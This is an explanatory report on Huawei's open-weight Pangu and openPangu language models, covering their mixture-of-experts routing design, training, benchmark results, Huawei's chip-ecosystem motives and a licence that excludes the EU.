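# Huawei's open-weight Pangu models: the June 2025 release and openPangu

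## What did Huawei release on 30 June 2025, and how do the models work?

Pangu is a family of AI models that Huawei launched in 2021. It includes models for language, computer vision and scientific computing (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). On 20 June 2025, Huawei Cloud announced the latest commercial generation, Pangu Models 5.5 (Huawei Cloud, 2025). On 30 June, Huawei announced that it was opening two Pangu language models for anyone to download: Pangu Pro MoE, with 72 billion parameters, and a model with 7 billion. Huawei presented the move as part of its "Ascend ecosystem strategy" (CNBC, *China's Huawei open-sources AI models*, 2025).

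A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights other people can download and run, even if its maker doesn't publish the training data or code, or grant a permissive licence. Running the model also requires inference code, the software that loads the weights and uses them to generate text.

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI processors, or neural processing units (NPUs). CNBC describes them as China's leading competitor to Nvidia's chips. US rules bar Nvidia from selling its advanced products in China. Programs use Ascend chips through a software layer named CANN, which Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) describes as a bridge between AI training frameworks and the hardware. Practitioners cited in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* put the chips roughly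 two generations behind the best foreign ones. Huawei trained both Pangu models on Ascend chips and designed the larger one to suit them.

The "MoE" in the larger model's name stands for mixture of experts. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. An MoE model instead splits part of each layer into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and their number largely determines the amount of computation per token. The chips must still hold all the experts in memory, because the router may send the next token to any of them. At two bytes per parameter, 72 billion parameters take up about 144 gigabytes, which is more than two of the 64-gigabyte Ascend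 chips that Huawei used to train the 7B model can hold. The experts therefore have to be spread across several chips, and it matters a good deal how evenly the work is divided among those chips.

### What people could download, and when

Less was available on 30 June 2025 than some reports implied. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* counts three products that Huawei opened that day, and zhangxinyue lists the 7B model, the 72B model and inference technology for Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*, the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, its basic inference code and tools for running large MoE models were already on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting platform where Huawei publishes as Ascend Tribe, while the 7B model was to follow "soon".

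Huawei uploaded the 7B weights no later than 21 August 2025, 52 days after the 30 June release. Featherless' *openPangu-Embedded-7B* (2025), a listing on a model-hosting service, gives that date for a third party's copy of the weights. By then the model was branded openPangu, a name Huawei has also used for later releases.

Even the 72B release lacked quantised weights. ascend-tribe's model card, *盘古 Pro MoE*, lists them as still to come, though it lists accelerated inference code for Ascend as already out. Quantising a model means storing its numbers at lower precision, here 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory and speeds up the arithmetic. Huawei measured its published speeds on a quantised model, so anyone with only the 16-bit files would have had to quantise them before trying to match those speeds. The card also specifies Huawei's own licence agreement rather than a standard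 open-source one. Within days of the release, an anonymous paper alleged that Pangu Pro MoE had copied from an Alibaba model, which Huawei denied, as Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

### How Pangu Pro MoE shares out the work

*Pangu Pro MoE* (Tang, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a well-known problem with MoE models. An ordinary router scores all the experts for a token and picks the few with the highest scores, regardless of which chips they are on. If several of them are on one chip, that chip has extra work while others are idle, and the layer cannot finish until the busiest chip does.

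They measure the problem with an imbalance score. For a batch X of tokens spread over M chips, let Tᵢ be the number of expert computations that chip i performs. Then

IS(X) = (largest Tᵢ − smallest Tᵢ) / (number of tokens in X).

A score of 0 means that every chip performs the same number of expert computations.

Huawei's remedy, Mixture of Grouped Experts (MoGE), changes the selection rule so that the score is 0 by construction. Each MoE layer of Pangu Pro MoE has 64 routed experts in 8 groups of 8, plus 4 shared experts that process every token. For each token the layer does the following:

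1. The router multiplies the token's internal representation h by a matrix W and applies a softmax, a function that turns the results into 64 positive scores adding up to 1: S = softmax(Wᵀh).
2. Within each group, the router keeps the highest score and sets the other seven to zero. (In general it keeps K/M experts per group, where K is the number of routed experts per token and M the number of groups; here both are 8.)
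3. The eight selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each weighted by its score, together with the output of the shared experts.

Suppose each group has its own chip and one token arrives. Three of its eight highest-scoring experts might be on chip 2, two on chip 5, and one each on chips 1, 3 and 8, leaving none on chips 4, 6 and 7. An ordinary router would choose those eight, so chip 2 would run three experts while three chips ran none, and the imbalance score for this token would be 3 − 0 = 3. Under MoGE, each chip runs only its own highest-scoring expert, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Lower-scoring experts on chips 4, 6 and 7 replace two of the experts on chip 2 and one on chip 5.

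A router that picked 8 of 64 experts uniformly at random would divide a token's work evenly about 0.4% of the time. There are C(64, 8) = 4,426,165,368 ways to pick the experts, and 8⁸ = 16,777,216 of them take exactly one from each group. This is only an illustration, because real routers are not random and developers train them to balance load. Unevenness also partly averages out over a batch, but slowly. Tang and colleagues simulated random routing with the same 64 experts, 8 choices and 8 chips for batches of 16 tokens, and found some imbalance almost every time.

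MoGE gives up some flexibility, since its router can use only that same 0.4% of the possible expert combinations. It is hard to tell whether this restriction reduces quality by comparing MoGE with other companies' models, because they also differ in data and training.

Grouping balances the load between groups but not within them, because the router could still send every token to the same expert in each group. So the team added a penalty during training, α Σ fᵢpᵢ, where fᵢ reflects how often tokens go to expert i, pᵢ is that expert's average score, and α sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows when the experts that receive the most tokens also have the highest average scores, so training pushes the router to spread tokens more evenly.

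Huawei's engineers used different layouts for inference and training instead of the textbook arrangement of one group per chip. For inference, they divided the routed experts into four sets and split each expert's matrices across two chips, because keeping whole experts on single chips makes computation efficient but loads uneven, while splitting them does the reverse. For training, they divided the experts into only two sets to reduce communication between chips. The counts stay equal in both layouts as long as each group is kept together. Tang and colleagues report that in training MoGE cut the largest gap in execution time between devices by more than half, though execution times did not reach the perfect balance in the formula.

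### Size, training and test results

The model has 71.99 billion parameters, of which 16.50 billion, or about 23%, are active for any token. This share is larger than 8 out of 64 because, in each of the 48 layers, a token uses four shared experts in addition to 8 of the 64 others, as well as all the parameters outside the experts. The team chose these dimensions by simulating how candidate models with 60 to 80 billion parameters would run on two Ascend products, the 300I Duo and the 800I A2, and picking the one with the best predicted speed.

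Tang and colleagues report pre-training the model on 13 trillion tokens, using about 4,000 Ascend NPUs, but ascend-tribe's model card gives 15 trillion. The paper's figure is better supported because it is broken down into phases that add up to the total: 9.6 trillion tokens of general text, 3 trillion weighted towards science, code and worked reasoning, and 0.4 trillion of the highest-quality material. The card doesn't explain the other 2 trillion. After pre-training, the team fine-tuned the model on example answers, with three reasoning tasks for every task of another kind, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

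Huawei's headline result was that Pangu Pro MoE beat two dense models of 32 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and GLM-Z1-32B from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The detailed scores are more mixed. Huawei ran the comparison itself, querying rival models through their makers' interfaces where those existed and otherwise running its own copies. A selection:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen3-32B | GLM-Z1-32B |
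|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 82.6 | 78.6 | not given |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 91.1 | 89.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.7 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| SuperGPQA | Specialist knowledge | 54.8 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | Broad knowledge, corrected questions | 81.5 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 59.6 | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
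| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 68.1 | 70.9 | 63.6 |

Pangu Pro MoE scored higher than Qwen3-32B on ten of the 17 benchmarks and lower on seven. Four of the ten wins were by less than half a point, which is too little to mean much. Pangu did better on knowledge and science, and worse on both programming tests and both AIME math exams. It also beat GLM-Z1-32B on ten of the thirteen benchmarks for which Huawei had scores. Overall, it seems roughly on par with Qwen3-32B, using about half as many active parameters but keeping more than twice as many parameters in memory.

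Tang and colleagues report that Pangu Pro MoE generated 1,148 output tokens per second per card on the Ascend 800I A2, using 8-bit quantisation, inputs of 2,048 tokens, four accelerators and 456 simultaneous requests. Each request received a new token about every 99 milliseconds, so an individual user would have seen about ten tokens per second. Under the same limit of roughly 100 milliseconds per token, an unnamed dense 32B model generated 973 tokens per second per card and a dense 72B model 583. Pangu's 18% advantage over the 32B model may be slightly overstated, since the 32B model was run at 86 milliseconds per token, below the limit. With a single request, the 32B model was faster, taking 16.3 milliseconds per token against 18.4 for Pangu Pro MoE, so Pangu's speed advantage depends on serving many requests at once.

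The higher figure of 1,528 tokens per second comes from speculative decoding, in which a lightweight add-on drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. It depends on the full model accepting a high proportion of the drafts, and the batch was also larger, at 584 requests. The cheaper 300I Duo reached 201 tokens per second without speculative decoding and 321 with it. These results date from 2025, and all the models compared ran on Ascend hardware, so the results don't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia.

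### Pangu Embedded 7B and its two modes

The smaller model is dense, and Huawei designed it for edge computing, meaning devices with limited memory and power. Long answers are a bigger problem for this model than balancing work across chips. Models trained to reason write out their reasoning before they reply, sometimes using more than 32,000 tokens for one hard problem, and every token requires a full pass through the model. In *Pangu Embedded*, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted one model that could reason at length when a question required it and answer directly otherwise. They call these modes slow and fast thinking, after the psychological theory of two systems of thought.

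Huawei's team built the slow mode first. A stronger "teacher" model wrote solutions to a large pool of problems, and the 7B model learned from them in repeated rounds. Before each round, the team had the current 7B model attempt each problem several times and scored the problem's difficulty as 1 minus the fraction of correct attempts. Problems that the model solved about half the time, or slightly more often, were most likely to be selected for that round. An early experiment supported this preference for middling difficulty. Training on a balanced mix of easy and hard problems gave 50.4% on AIME 2024, against 45.4% for a mostly easy set, 48.8% for a mostly hard one and 43.3% for all the data unfiltered. After each round, the team blended the new weights with those of the previous round to keep the model from losing earlier skills.

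The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 1,024 Ascend NPUs, with another 256 for a reference copy of the model. The method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Answers that all score the same provide no training signal, so the team skipped such cases and trained mostly on problems of medium difficulty.

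They added the fast mode only after training the slow one. They fine-tuned the slow model on short, direct answers mixed with long ones from its earlier training, using a label in the prompt to mark which style was wanted. This staged training worked better than teaching both styles together from a simple mixture. In slow mode, the staged model scored 81.9 on AIME 2024 and 67.1 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 70.2 and 50.5 for the model trained on the mixture. However, the staged model scored 68.0 on GPQA-Diamond, below the 72.2 of a version trained only for slow thinking.

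Another variant chooses the mode itself. Chen and colleagues had language models rate mathematics problems from 1 to 5 for the amount of calculation and the number of reasoning steps. Problems rated 2 or lower on both scales counted as easy and were given short answers, while the rest were given long reasoning between special markers. After fine-tuning on about 300,000 examples of each kind, the model learned to include a reasoning block for hard problems and omit it for easy ones. The team studied this mainly on mathematics, so it is less certain how well the model chooses for other questions.

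In Huawei's tests the 7B model in slow mode beat Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on all five benchmarks of the main comparison. The weights that people can actually download have a weaker record. The card for the published model, from ascend-tribe, lists slow-mode scores that fall short of the paper's on four of the five:

| Benchmark | Fast mode, paper | Slow mode, paper | Slow mode, published weights | Qwen3-8B slow mode, paper |
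|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.8 | 81.9 | 71.6 | 79.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.2 | 67.1 | 54.0 | 61.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 93.9 | 85.8 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.2 | 79.0 | 76.3 | 72.5 |

According to the card's figures, the published model leads Qwen3-8B in science and general knowledge but trails it in competition mathematics, programming and Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. Different testing methods may explain part of the gap between these figures and those of Chen and colleagues, who gave the model worked examples in most of their tests and used a special sampling procedure to prevent repetition. The card describes tests with an empty system prompt and no added reasoning instructions. The published weights may also come from a different training run. In either case, the card's figures are the better guide to how the downloadable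 model performs.

The published version also switches modes differently from the model in the paper, which picks its own mode by default. According to the card, it always starts in slow mode, and a user who wants a quick answer adds "/no_think" to the end of the question.

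## Why did Huawei open the models, and what does the licence allow?

Huawei's stated reason for opening the two models was to promote its chips. In its announcement of 30 June 2025, the company called the release another key measure in its "Ascend ecosystem strategy" and said it would speed up the adoption of AI across "thousands of industries", according to Newsio's *China’s Huawei open-sources AI models as it seeks adoption* (2025), a repost of CNBC's full report. Huawei also invited developers, companies and researchers worldwide to download the models and send feedback. On its welcome page, openPangu also invites partners to help build a "more prosperous, open, and win-win Ascend ecosystem".

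A chip is worth buying only if it has an ecosystem of software, working examples, and engineers who know how to use them. Nvidia has a long lead because, as Xinhua notes, it has spent nearly two decades developing CUDA, the software layer for its own chips.

### How a free model could sell chips

Models and chips are what economists call complements. People use them together, so making one cheaper raises demand for the other. Huawei can give away a model and still gain if enough users then buy Ascend hardware or rent it through Huawei's cloud.

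The chip is only part of the cost of switching to Ascend. A company with programs written for CUDA also has to adapt them to CANN, find out which operations run slowly or fail, and tune the model again, so it might reasonably turn down an Ascend chip even at a lower price. A model that Huawei has already tuned for Ascend removes some of that work, which can be a large saving, and gives the company's engineers a working example to copy when they move their own models.

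The instructions supplied with Pangu Pro MoE rely on Huawei's products. The sample program in ascend-tribe's model card needs CANN and torch-npu, an add-on that lets the PyTorch framework run on Ascend chips. The card's other option uses MindSpore, Huawei's own AI framework. By 2026, developers could get openPangu-2.0-Pro either from GitCode or through Huawei Cloud's ModelArts Studio, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026).

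Analysts largely saw the June 2025 release as a way to sell Huawei's other products. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expected it to "incentivize the use of other Huawei products", Newsio reports. Marc Einstein of Counterpoint Research said Huawei was weaker than DeepSeek and Baidu in software overall but didn't need to match them, because it aimed to use open-source products to drive hardware sales. Ray Wang of Constellation Research compared the approach to Google's, which also makes both AI chips and open models.

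None of them offered sales figures to show that the strategy works, and it could fail in two obvious ways. Users could take the model without buying the chips. Volunteers were already working on converting openPangu-2.0-Pro to run on Nvidia GPUs, according to Open Source For You. Customers who do want Ascend chips could also run another developer's free model on them, but that would hurt Huawei much less, since it would still sell the hardware. Developers that sell only models have a harder problem. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese open-weight models, says it is uncertain whether the various strategies for making money from such models are viable in the long term.

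Huawei may also benefit from outside feedback. At the Huawei Connect conference in September 2025, Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that customers had raised many issues with Ascend. The Digital Insider (2025), in *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025*, interprets the company's open-source commitments as a response to such complaints, because outside developers can inspect open code and help to fix it. This reasoning applies more to CANN, which Huawei opened in August 2025, than to Pangu. Developers who run an open-weight model can find that a chip is slow at some operation, but they have to fix the problem in underlying software such as CANN.

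### The pressure of export controls

US policy made the software problem more urgent. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) recounts that Washington has barred Huawei from acquiring advanced components since 2019. The controls limit the chips Huawei can make, but they also keep Nvidia's best products out of China. This gives Huawei customers who might otherwise never have considered Ascend, but who still need software that works.

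Three weeks before the Pangu release, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued that open source and chip-packaging techniques would help China withstand US export controls, Lim reports. These techniques join several chips into one unit, which can make up for some of the weakness of each. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Xu later said that export controls and supply constraints had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain and find its own path to market or risk obsolescence. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group described the resulting company to CNBC as a "muscular technology juggernaut" that spans AI hardware and software.

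The case for using open models to sell Huawei's hardware is weaker abroad. Einstein expected open models to appeal in developing countries, where businesses are more sensitive to price, and Huawei was trying to sell AI data centre equipment overseas. But in May 2025, about seven weeks before the release, the US government warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere broke its rules, according to a Bloomberg headline linked in the Hacker News discussion *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs* (buyucu, 2025). A foreign company that liked Pangu would have had to weigh that warning before buying the hardware.

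Huawei may have had motives besides selling chips. Baidu opened its Ernie models on the same day as Huawei's announcement, and open release was already common among Chinese developers, so a company that kept everything closed risked being overlooked. Opening the models could also win political favour. Stanford HAI notes the Chinese government's support for open-weight development, and Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society in 2026, treats openness as part of China's strategic narrative. Huawei mentioned neither motive in its announcement, so how much they influenced the decision can only be inferred.

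### How Huawei restated its reasons

On 5 August 2025, five weeks after the Pangu release, Huawei opened CANN. Xu said at the event that computing power remained at the core of the company's AI strategy, Xinhua reports. He was putting chips ahead of models, and "remained" implies that this was already company policy.

In a speech that September, Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei Cloud, said Huawei used openPangu to provide "best practices" for training and running AI, so that developers could use Huawei's computing power efficiently. The company was also developing a closed-source Pangu, he said (Huawei Cloud, 2025). He promised more investment in Pangu and help for customers who wanted models for their own industries. By the company's count, Pangu models were in use in more than 500 scenarios across over 30 industries, including finance, coal mining, railways and weather forecasting.

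The name Pangu covers two different offers. Anyone who accepts the licence can download openPangu and run it on their own machines. The commercial service runs on Huawei's cloud, and customers pay by use or by monthly or yearly subscription. According to Huawei Cloud's *Notes and Constraints* (2025), customers could use the models and computing resources they bought only in the company's Guiyang region, in south-west China. In its *Legal Clauses*, Huawei Cloud also reserves the right to decide who gets access to the service experience. Huawei can withdraw or reprice a cloud service like this, but not weights that people have already downloaded.

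A year later, on 17 September 2026, Wang Tao, then rotating chairman, set out the strategy again at Huawei Connect. 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, summarises it in three parts:

- Computing power is the core of Huawei's AI strategy, and the company will continue to make its money from hardware.
- Huawei will build an open computing ecosystem in which developers can train the mainstream large models directly on its chips.
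- Huawei will use Pangu to make its own products more intelligent and more competitive.

These statements agree with the one from June 2025 on the main point, which is that Huawei was selling computing power all along and the open models were meant to make it easier to use. Huawei had never announced a plan to make money by selling open models, so it would be a mistake to read Wang's speech as a retreat from one.

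Huawei changed the role it assigned to Pangu. In June 2025, the open models were supposed to help spread AI through thousands of industries. Three months later, Zhang described openPangu mainly as a demonstration for developers, and spoke of industry in connection with the wider Pangu range. Wang, as reported by 李, gave Pangu the narrower role of serving Huawei's own products, with other developers' models having a prominent place on Huawei's chips. But Wang did not say that Huawei would stop selling Pangu to industrial customers, and the company could do all of these things at once.

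In June 2026 Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's consumer device business, said that the company wanted to make Pangu the best large model in the world. This fits less well with the idea of Pangu as a demonstration model, which only has to be good enough to show off the chip. Yu's ambition makes more sense for a model that is going into Huawei's devices, where its quality affects whether people buy them. Wang described a similar role for Pangu three months later. Yu's remark may also have been routine product-launch publicity.

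Huawei's actions are better evidence of its motives than its slogans, and they mostly support the hardware explanation. On 28 September 2026 it published the code for training openPangu 2.0. The release included a version of VERL, an open-source reinforcement learning framework, that Huawei had adapted to Ascend clusters. 李 describes the main training framework as suitable for language, vision-language and multimodal models. Code like this is very useful to a company deciding whether it can train its own model on Ascend, but of little use to someone who only wants a chatbot.

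### What the licence permits

In the June 2025 card for Pangu Pro MoE, Huawei names the licence the Pangu Model License Agreement and says its purpose is to allow use of the model and further development of AI. By the time of *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, a 74-billion-parameter model, Huawei had renamed the licence "openPangu Model License Agreement Version 1.0" and slightly changed its description, calling it "intended to be used permissively". The Hugging Face page for Warmthia's *pangu*, a copy of the 7B model, also lists version 1.0.

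In software, a permissive licence generally lets people use, change, sell and redistribute the work with few conditions, usually little more than keeping the copyright notice. Huawei's use of "permissively" in the card describes an intention, and the company refers readers to the LICENSE file in each model's repository for the actual terms. A business that wants to sell a product based on Pangu should rely on that file.

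Huawei also disclaims responsibility for the models' output. In both cards, it says that it does not guarantee the output to be accurate, safe or lawful, and that the output cannot replace professional advice in fields such as medicine and law. Such disclaimers are common, including in permissive software licences.

Unusually, clause 3 of the Pangu Pro MoE licence requires users to promise not to use the model in the European Union, "directly or indirectly". The ban covers downloading and modifying the model as well as running it. Reports from July 2026 describe a ban on EU use for openPangu 2.0 as well.

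The wording makes no exception for research or private use, and downloading the files in the EU is enough to breach it, even if the user never runs the model. The restriction depends on where the model is used, not on the user's nationality, so a German engineer could apparently run Pangu in Japan. The word "indirectly" is harder to interpret. If a company in Singapore runs the model on servers there and sells the service to customers in France, that could arguably count as indirect use within the EU. A cautious company would ask Huawei or keep French customers off the service.

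Because the promise is a condition of the licence, a person who breaks it probably has no permission to use the model. Huawei would have trouble finding out, because the weights can run in any country and third parties have put copies of both June 2025 models on Hugging Face, an international model-hosting site. The clause matters most to companies and universities whose lawyers check licences. It also helps Huawei argue that any use in Europe happened against its wishes.

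### Why exclude the EU?

Huawei gives no reason in its model cards for excluding the EU. The usual explanation, a reasonable inference by outsiders, is the EU's AI Act, which puts duties on companies that supply AI models in the EU, including those based elsewhere. In the discussion started by buyucu, one participant thought it strange to exclude the EU but not the US, and another pointed to the Act.

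The timing supports this explanation, because the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about a month after Huawei's release. Providers have to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission published its guidelines on the scope of these duties on 18 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Huawei therefore had to settle its licence before it could read them.

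A rough calculation shows which duties Pangu Pro MoE would have faced. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 16.5 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and Pangu Pro MoE is well above it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings much heavier duties. Pangu Pro MoE used about an eighth of that, so Huawei was probably not trying to escape the Act's strictest rules, at least with this model.

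Even the lighter duties were not urgent, because the Act gave providers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into line. It also exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and the training summary. Huawei could have used a standard open-source licence and had two years to prepare for the remaining duties. It may not have wanted to disclose anything about its training data, or its lawyers may have preferred to avoid the question. Data protection law and general product liability are other possible reasons.

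Under the same law, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek released major models in 2025 with no territorial limits in their licences. But the internet company Tencent (2025) excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea in the licence for its Hunyuan models. The AI Act does not apply in the UK or South Korea, so it cannot fully explain Tencent's list. The Act did not force any developer to exclude the EU, so doing so was evidently a decision about how much legal risk to accept.

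### How the terms compare with Qwen's and DeepSeek's

Alibaba and DeepSeek started out with their own licences. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023) covered some Qwen models as late as Qwen2-72B, in 2024, and a public licence database classes it as proprietary but free of charge. DeepSeek's first model licence, in a copy hosted by Tencent, let people modify the model, redistribute it and sell access to it over the internet. But anyone who passed the model on had to include DeepSeek's use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreements.

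By the time Huawei opened Pangu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had moved to standard licences for their leading open models. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence. Both licences allow commercial use, modification and redistribution anywhere in the world, provided that users keep the licence text and copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights, which users lose if they sue over patents in the work. Company lawyers have known these licences for years, but they have to review Huawei's from scratch and may well advise a company with European operations not to use the models.

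This is an odd result for a release that was meant to make adoption easier. Huawei does use a standard licence for the code of MindStudio, its set of development tools for Ascend, which is under the Mulan Permissive Software License, according to MindStudio's *LICENSE Statement*. Choose License's *Mulan Permissive Software License, Version 2* (2020) describes that licence as similar to Apache's and approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit body that maintains the best-known definition of open source. But CANN comes under Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0*, which users accept by downloading, installing or using the software. A developer who runs Pangu on Ascend may therefore have to deal with three licences, two of which Huawei wrote.

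### Why "open-weight" is the more exact term

Huawei and much of the press call the Pangu models open source, but Pangu Pro MoE does not meet the OSI's definition. Its licence excludes everyone in the EU, and the definition's fifth criterion forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The sixth criterion forbids restrictions on fields of use, such as business or genetic research. DeepSeek's original licence, which restricted use, would have failed the sixth.

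Even a better licence would not settle whether the models are open source, because the definition was written for software. Programmers normally change a program by editing its source code. They can change a model a great deal by training its weights further, without the original data or training code, but they cannot rebuild the model from the weights or check what data it was trained on. In 2024 the OSI therefore published a separate definition for AI. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

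On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights and inference code for Pangu Pro MoE. The model's technical paper gives only the amount and broad types of training text, which is not nearly enough to assemble a comparable collection, so the model does not meet the Open Source AI Definition. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 do not meet it either, despite their standard licences, because their developers neither published the training data nor described it in enough detail. All three are open-weight models. Unlike the other two, Pangu Pro MoE may not be used in the EU under its licence.

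## What has Huawei released as openPangu since then?

Huawei adopted the openPangu name between 30 June and 21 August 2025. At the 30 June release, the larger model was still named 盘古 (Pangu) Pro MoE on ascend-tribe's card. On 21 August, Featherless listed the 7B weights under the new name.

The table lists the releases up to early December 2026. B stands for billion and T for trillion, and context is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once.

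| Release | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context | Training tokens | What Huawei published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded-7B | By 21 August 2025 | 7B | all | 32K | about 19T | Weights, inference code |
| Embedded-1B | By 24 September 2025 | 1B | all | not given | about 10T | Weights |
| Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1 | 15 October 2025 | 718B | 39B | not given | not given | 16-bit and 8-bit weights, inference code |
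| R-7B-2512 | Probably December 2025 | 7B | all | 128K | about 30T | Weights, inference code |
| R-72B-2512 | Probably December 2025 | 74B | 15B | 128K | 24T | Weights, deployment guide |
| 2.0-Flash | 30 June 2026 | 92B | 6B | 512K | not given separately | Weights, basic inference code, operators |
| 2.0-Pro | 31 July 2026 | 505B | 18B | 512K | about 34T | Weights, basic inference code, technical report |
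| 2.0 training code | 28 September 2026 | – | – | – | – | Code for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| 2.1-Pro | 15 November 2026 | not given | not given | not given | not given | Hosted service on Huawei Cloud |

The first two dates are the latest possible release dates, because they come from third parties' copies. Huawei's model cards for the 2512 models have no date, but "2512" most likely stands for December 2025. The smallest model, *openPangu-Embedded-1B*, is a 26-layer dense model that Huawei tuned for the Atlas 200I A2, an Ascend product for small devices.

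Some press coverage contradicts this table. *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), a long article about openPangu 2.0 on the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives Flash 9.2 billion parameters, 0.6 billion of them active, and a release date of 12 June. Yu Chengdong announced the model at Huawei's developer conference that day. Huawei put the weights online on 30 June, according to *华为openPangu-2.0-Flash模型正式开源上线* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The 智东西 writer seems to have made a slip with the Chinese unit 亿, a hundred million, and written 92亿 instead of 920亿, or 92 billion. The file size confirms the larger figure. *openPangu-2.0-Flash-GGUF*, by the outside developer mrexodia, lists a 16-bit version of 183 gigabytes, which is 91.5 billion parameters at two bytes each. The 智东西 article also mentions a small Huawei model with 3 billion parameters, 0.2 billion of them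 active. If the writer made the same slip there, the true figures would be 30 billion and 2 billion.

Nine months before 2.0-Pro, Huawei released a 718-billion-parameter model trained on Ascend chips. Open Source For You nevertheless suggests that 2.0-Pro would be the first open-weight model above 500 billion parameters to complete its pre-training on Ascend.

### The 718B model and the December 2025 pair

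In May 2025 Huawei described the 718B design in a technical report, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), and said it had trained the model on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs. Few people could run the model when the weights came out. The instructions in 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), on Huawei's Ascend developer site, specify at least 32 cards with 64 gigabytes each, spread over four servers. The 16-bit weights alone fill about 1,436 of those 2,048 gigabytes. The 8-bit weights take half as much memory, but would still need a dozen cards.

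R-72B-2512 is closer to the model of June 2025 in size, and it seems to have dropped that model's main idea. Pangu Pro MoE used MoGE, which takes one expert from each of eight groups. The card for *openPangu-R-72B-2512* describes a router that picks the top 8 of 80 experts, and it doesn't mention groups. To balance the load, Huawei adjusts a bias for each expert. In the usual form of this technique, which DeepSeek also uses, expert i has a score sᵢ for the current token and a bias bᵢ that is the same for all tokens. The router picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step,

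bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(average load − loadᵢ),

so an overloaded expert becomes slightly less likely to be picked next time and an idle one slightly more likely. With 10,000 tokens in a batch, each of the 80 experts should receive 1,000. If one receives 1,800, its bias falls by u. A large u can make the loads swing back and forth, and a small one corrects them slowly. Huawei's version adapts the size of the change during training to damp those swings.

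MoGE guarantees an even split between groups for every token, while biases only push the loads towards balance over many tokens. But biases let the router choose 8 experts from 80 in about 29 billion ways, some 1,700 times as many as Pangu Pro MoE's router had.

Huawei has very likely dropped MoGE, though it hasn't said so. MoGE was the headline feature of the earlier model, so Huawei would have had little reason to leave it off this card if the new model used it. The card's figures alone don't rule out grouping, since eighty experts would divide evenly into eight groups of ten, and a grouped model would still need some way to balance the load within each group. But grouped routing is also missing from the list of unusual components that mrexodia had to reproduce to run Flash, a 2.0 model, on other hardware.

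Huawei also reduced the size of the KV cache, the memory where a model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. The cache grows with the length of the text. In R-72B-2512, Huawei halved the number of key-value groups but made each key longer, which reduced the cache by 37.5% overall. The smaller *openPangu-R-7B-2512* saves memory by restricting half of its layers to recent text.

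Both models score well above their predecessors in Huawei's own tests. These are slow-mode scores for the new models, with the June 2025 figures from *Pangu Pro MoE* and, for the older 7B model, from the card for its published weights:

| Benchmark | Pangu Pro MoE | R-72B-2512 | Embedded-7B | R-7B-2512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.7 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 86.5 |
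| MMLU-Pro | 82.6 | 84.8 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
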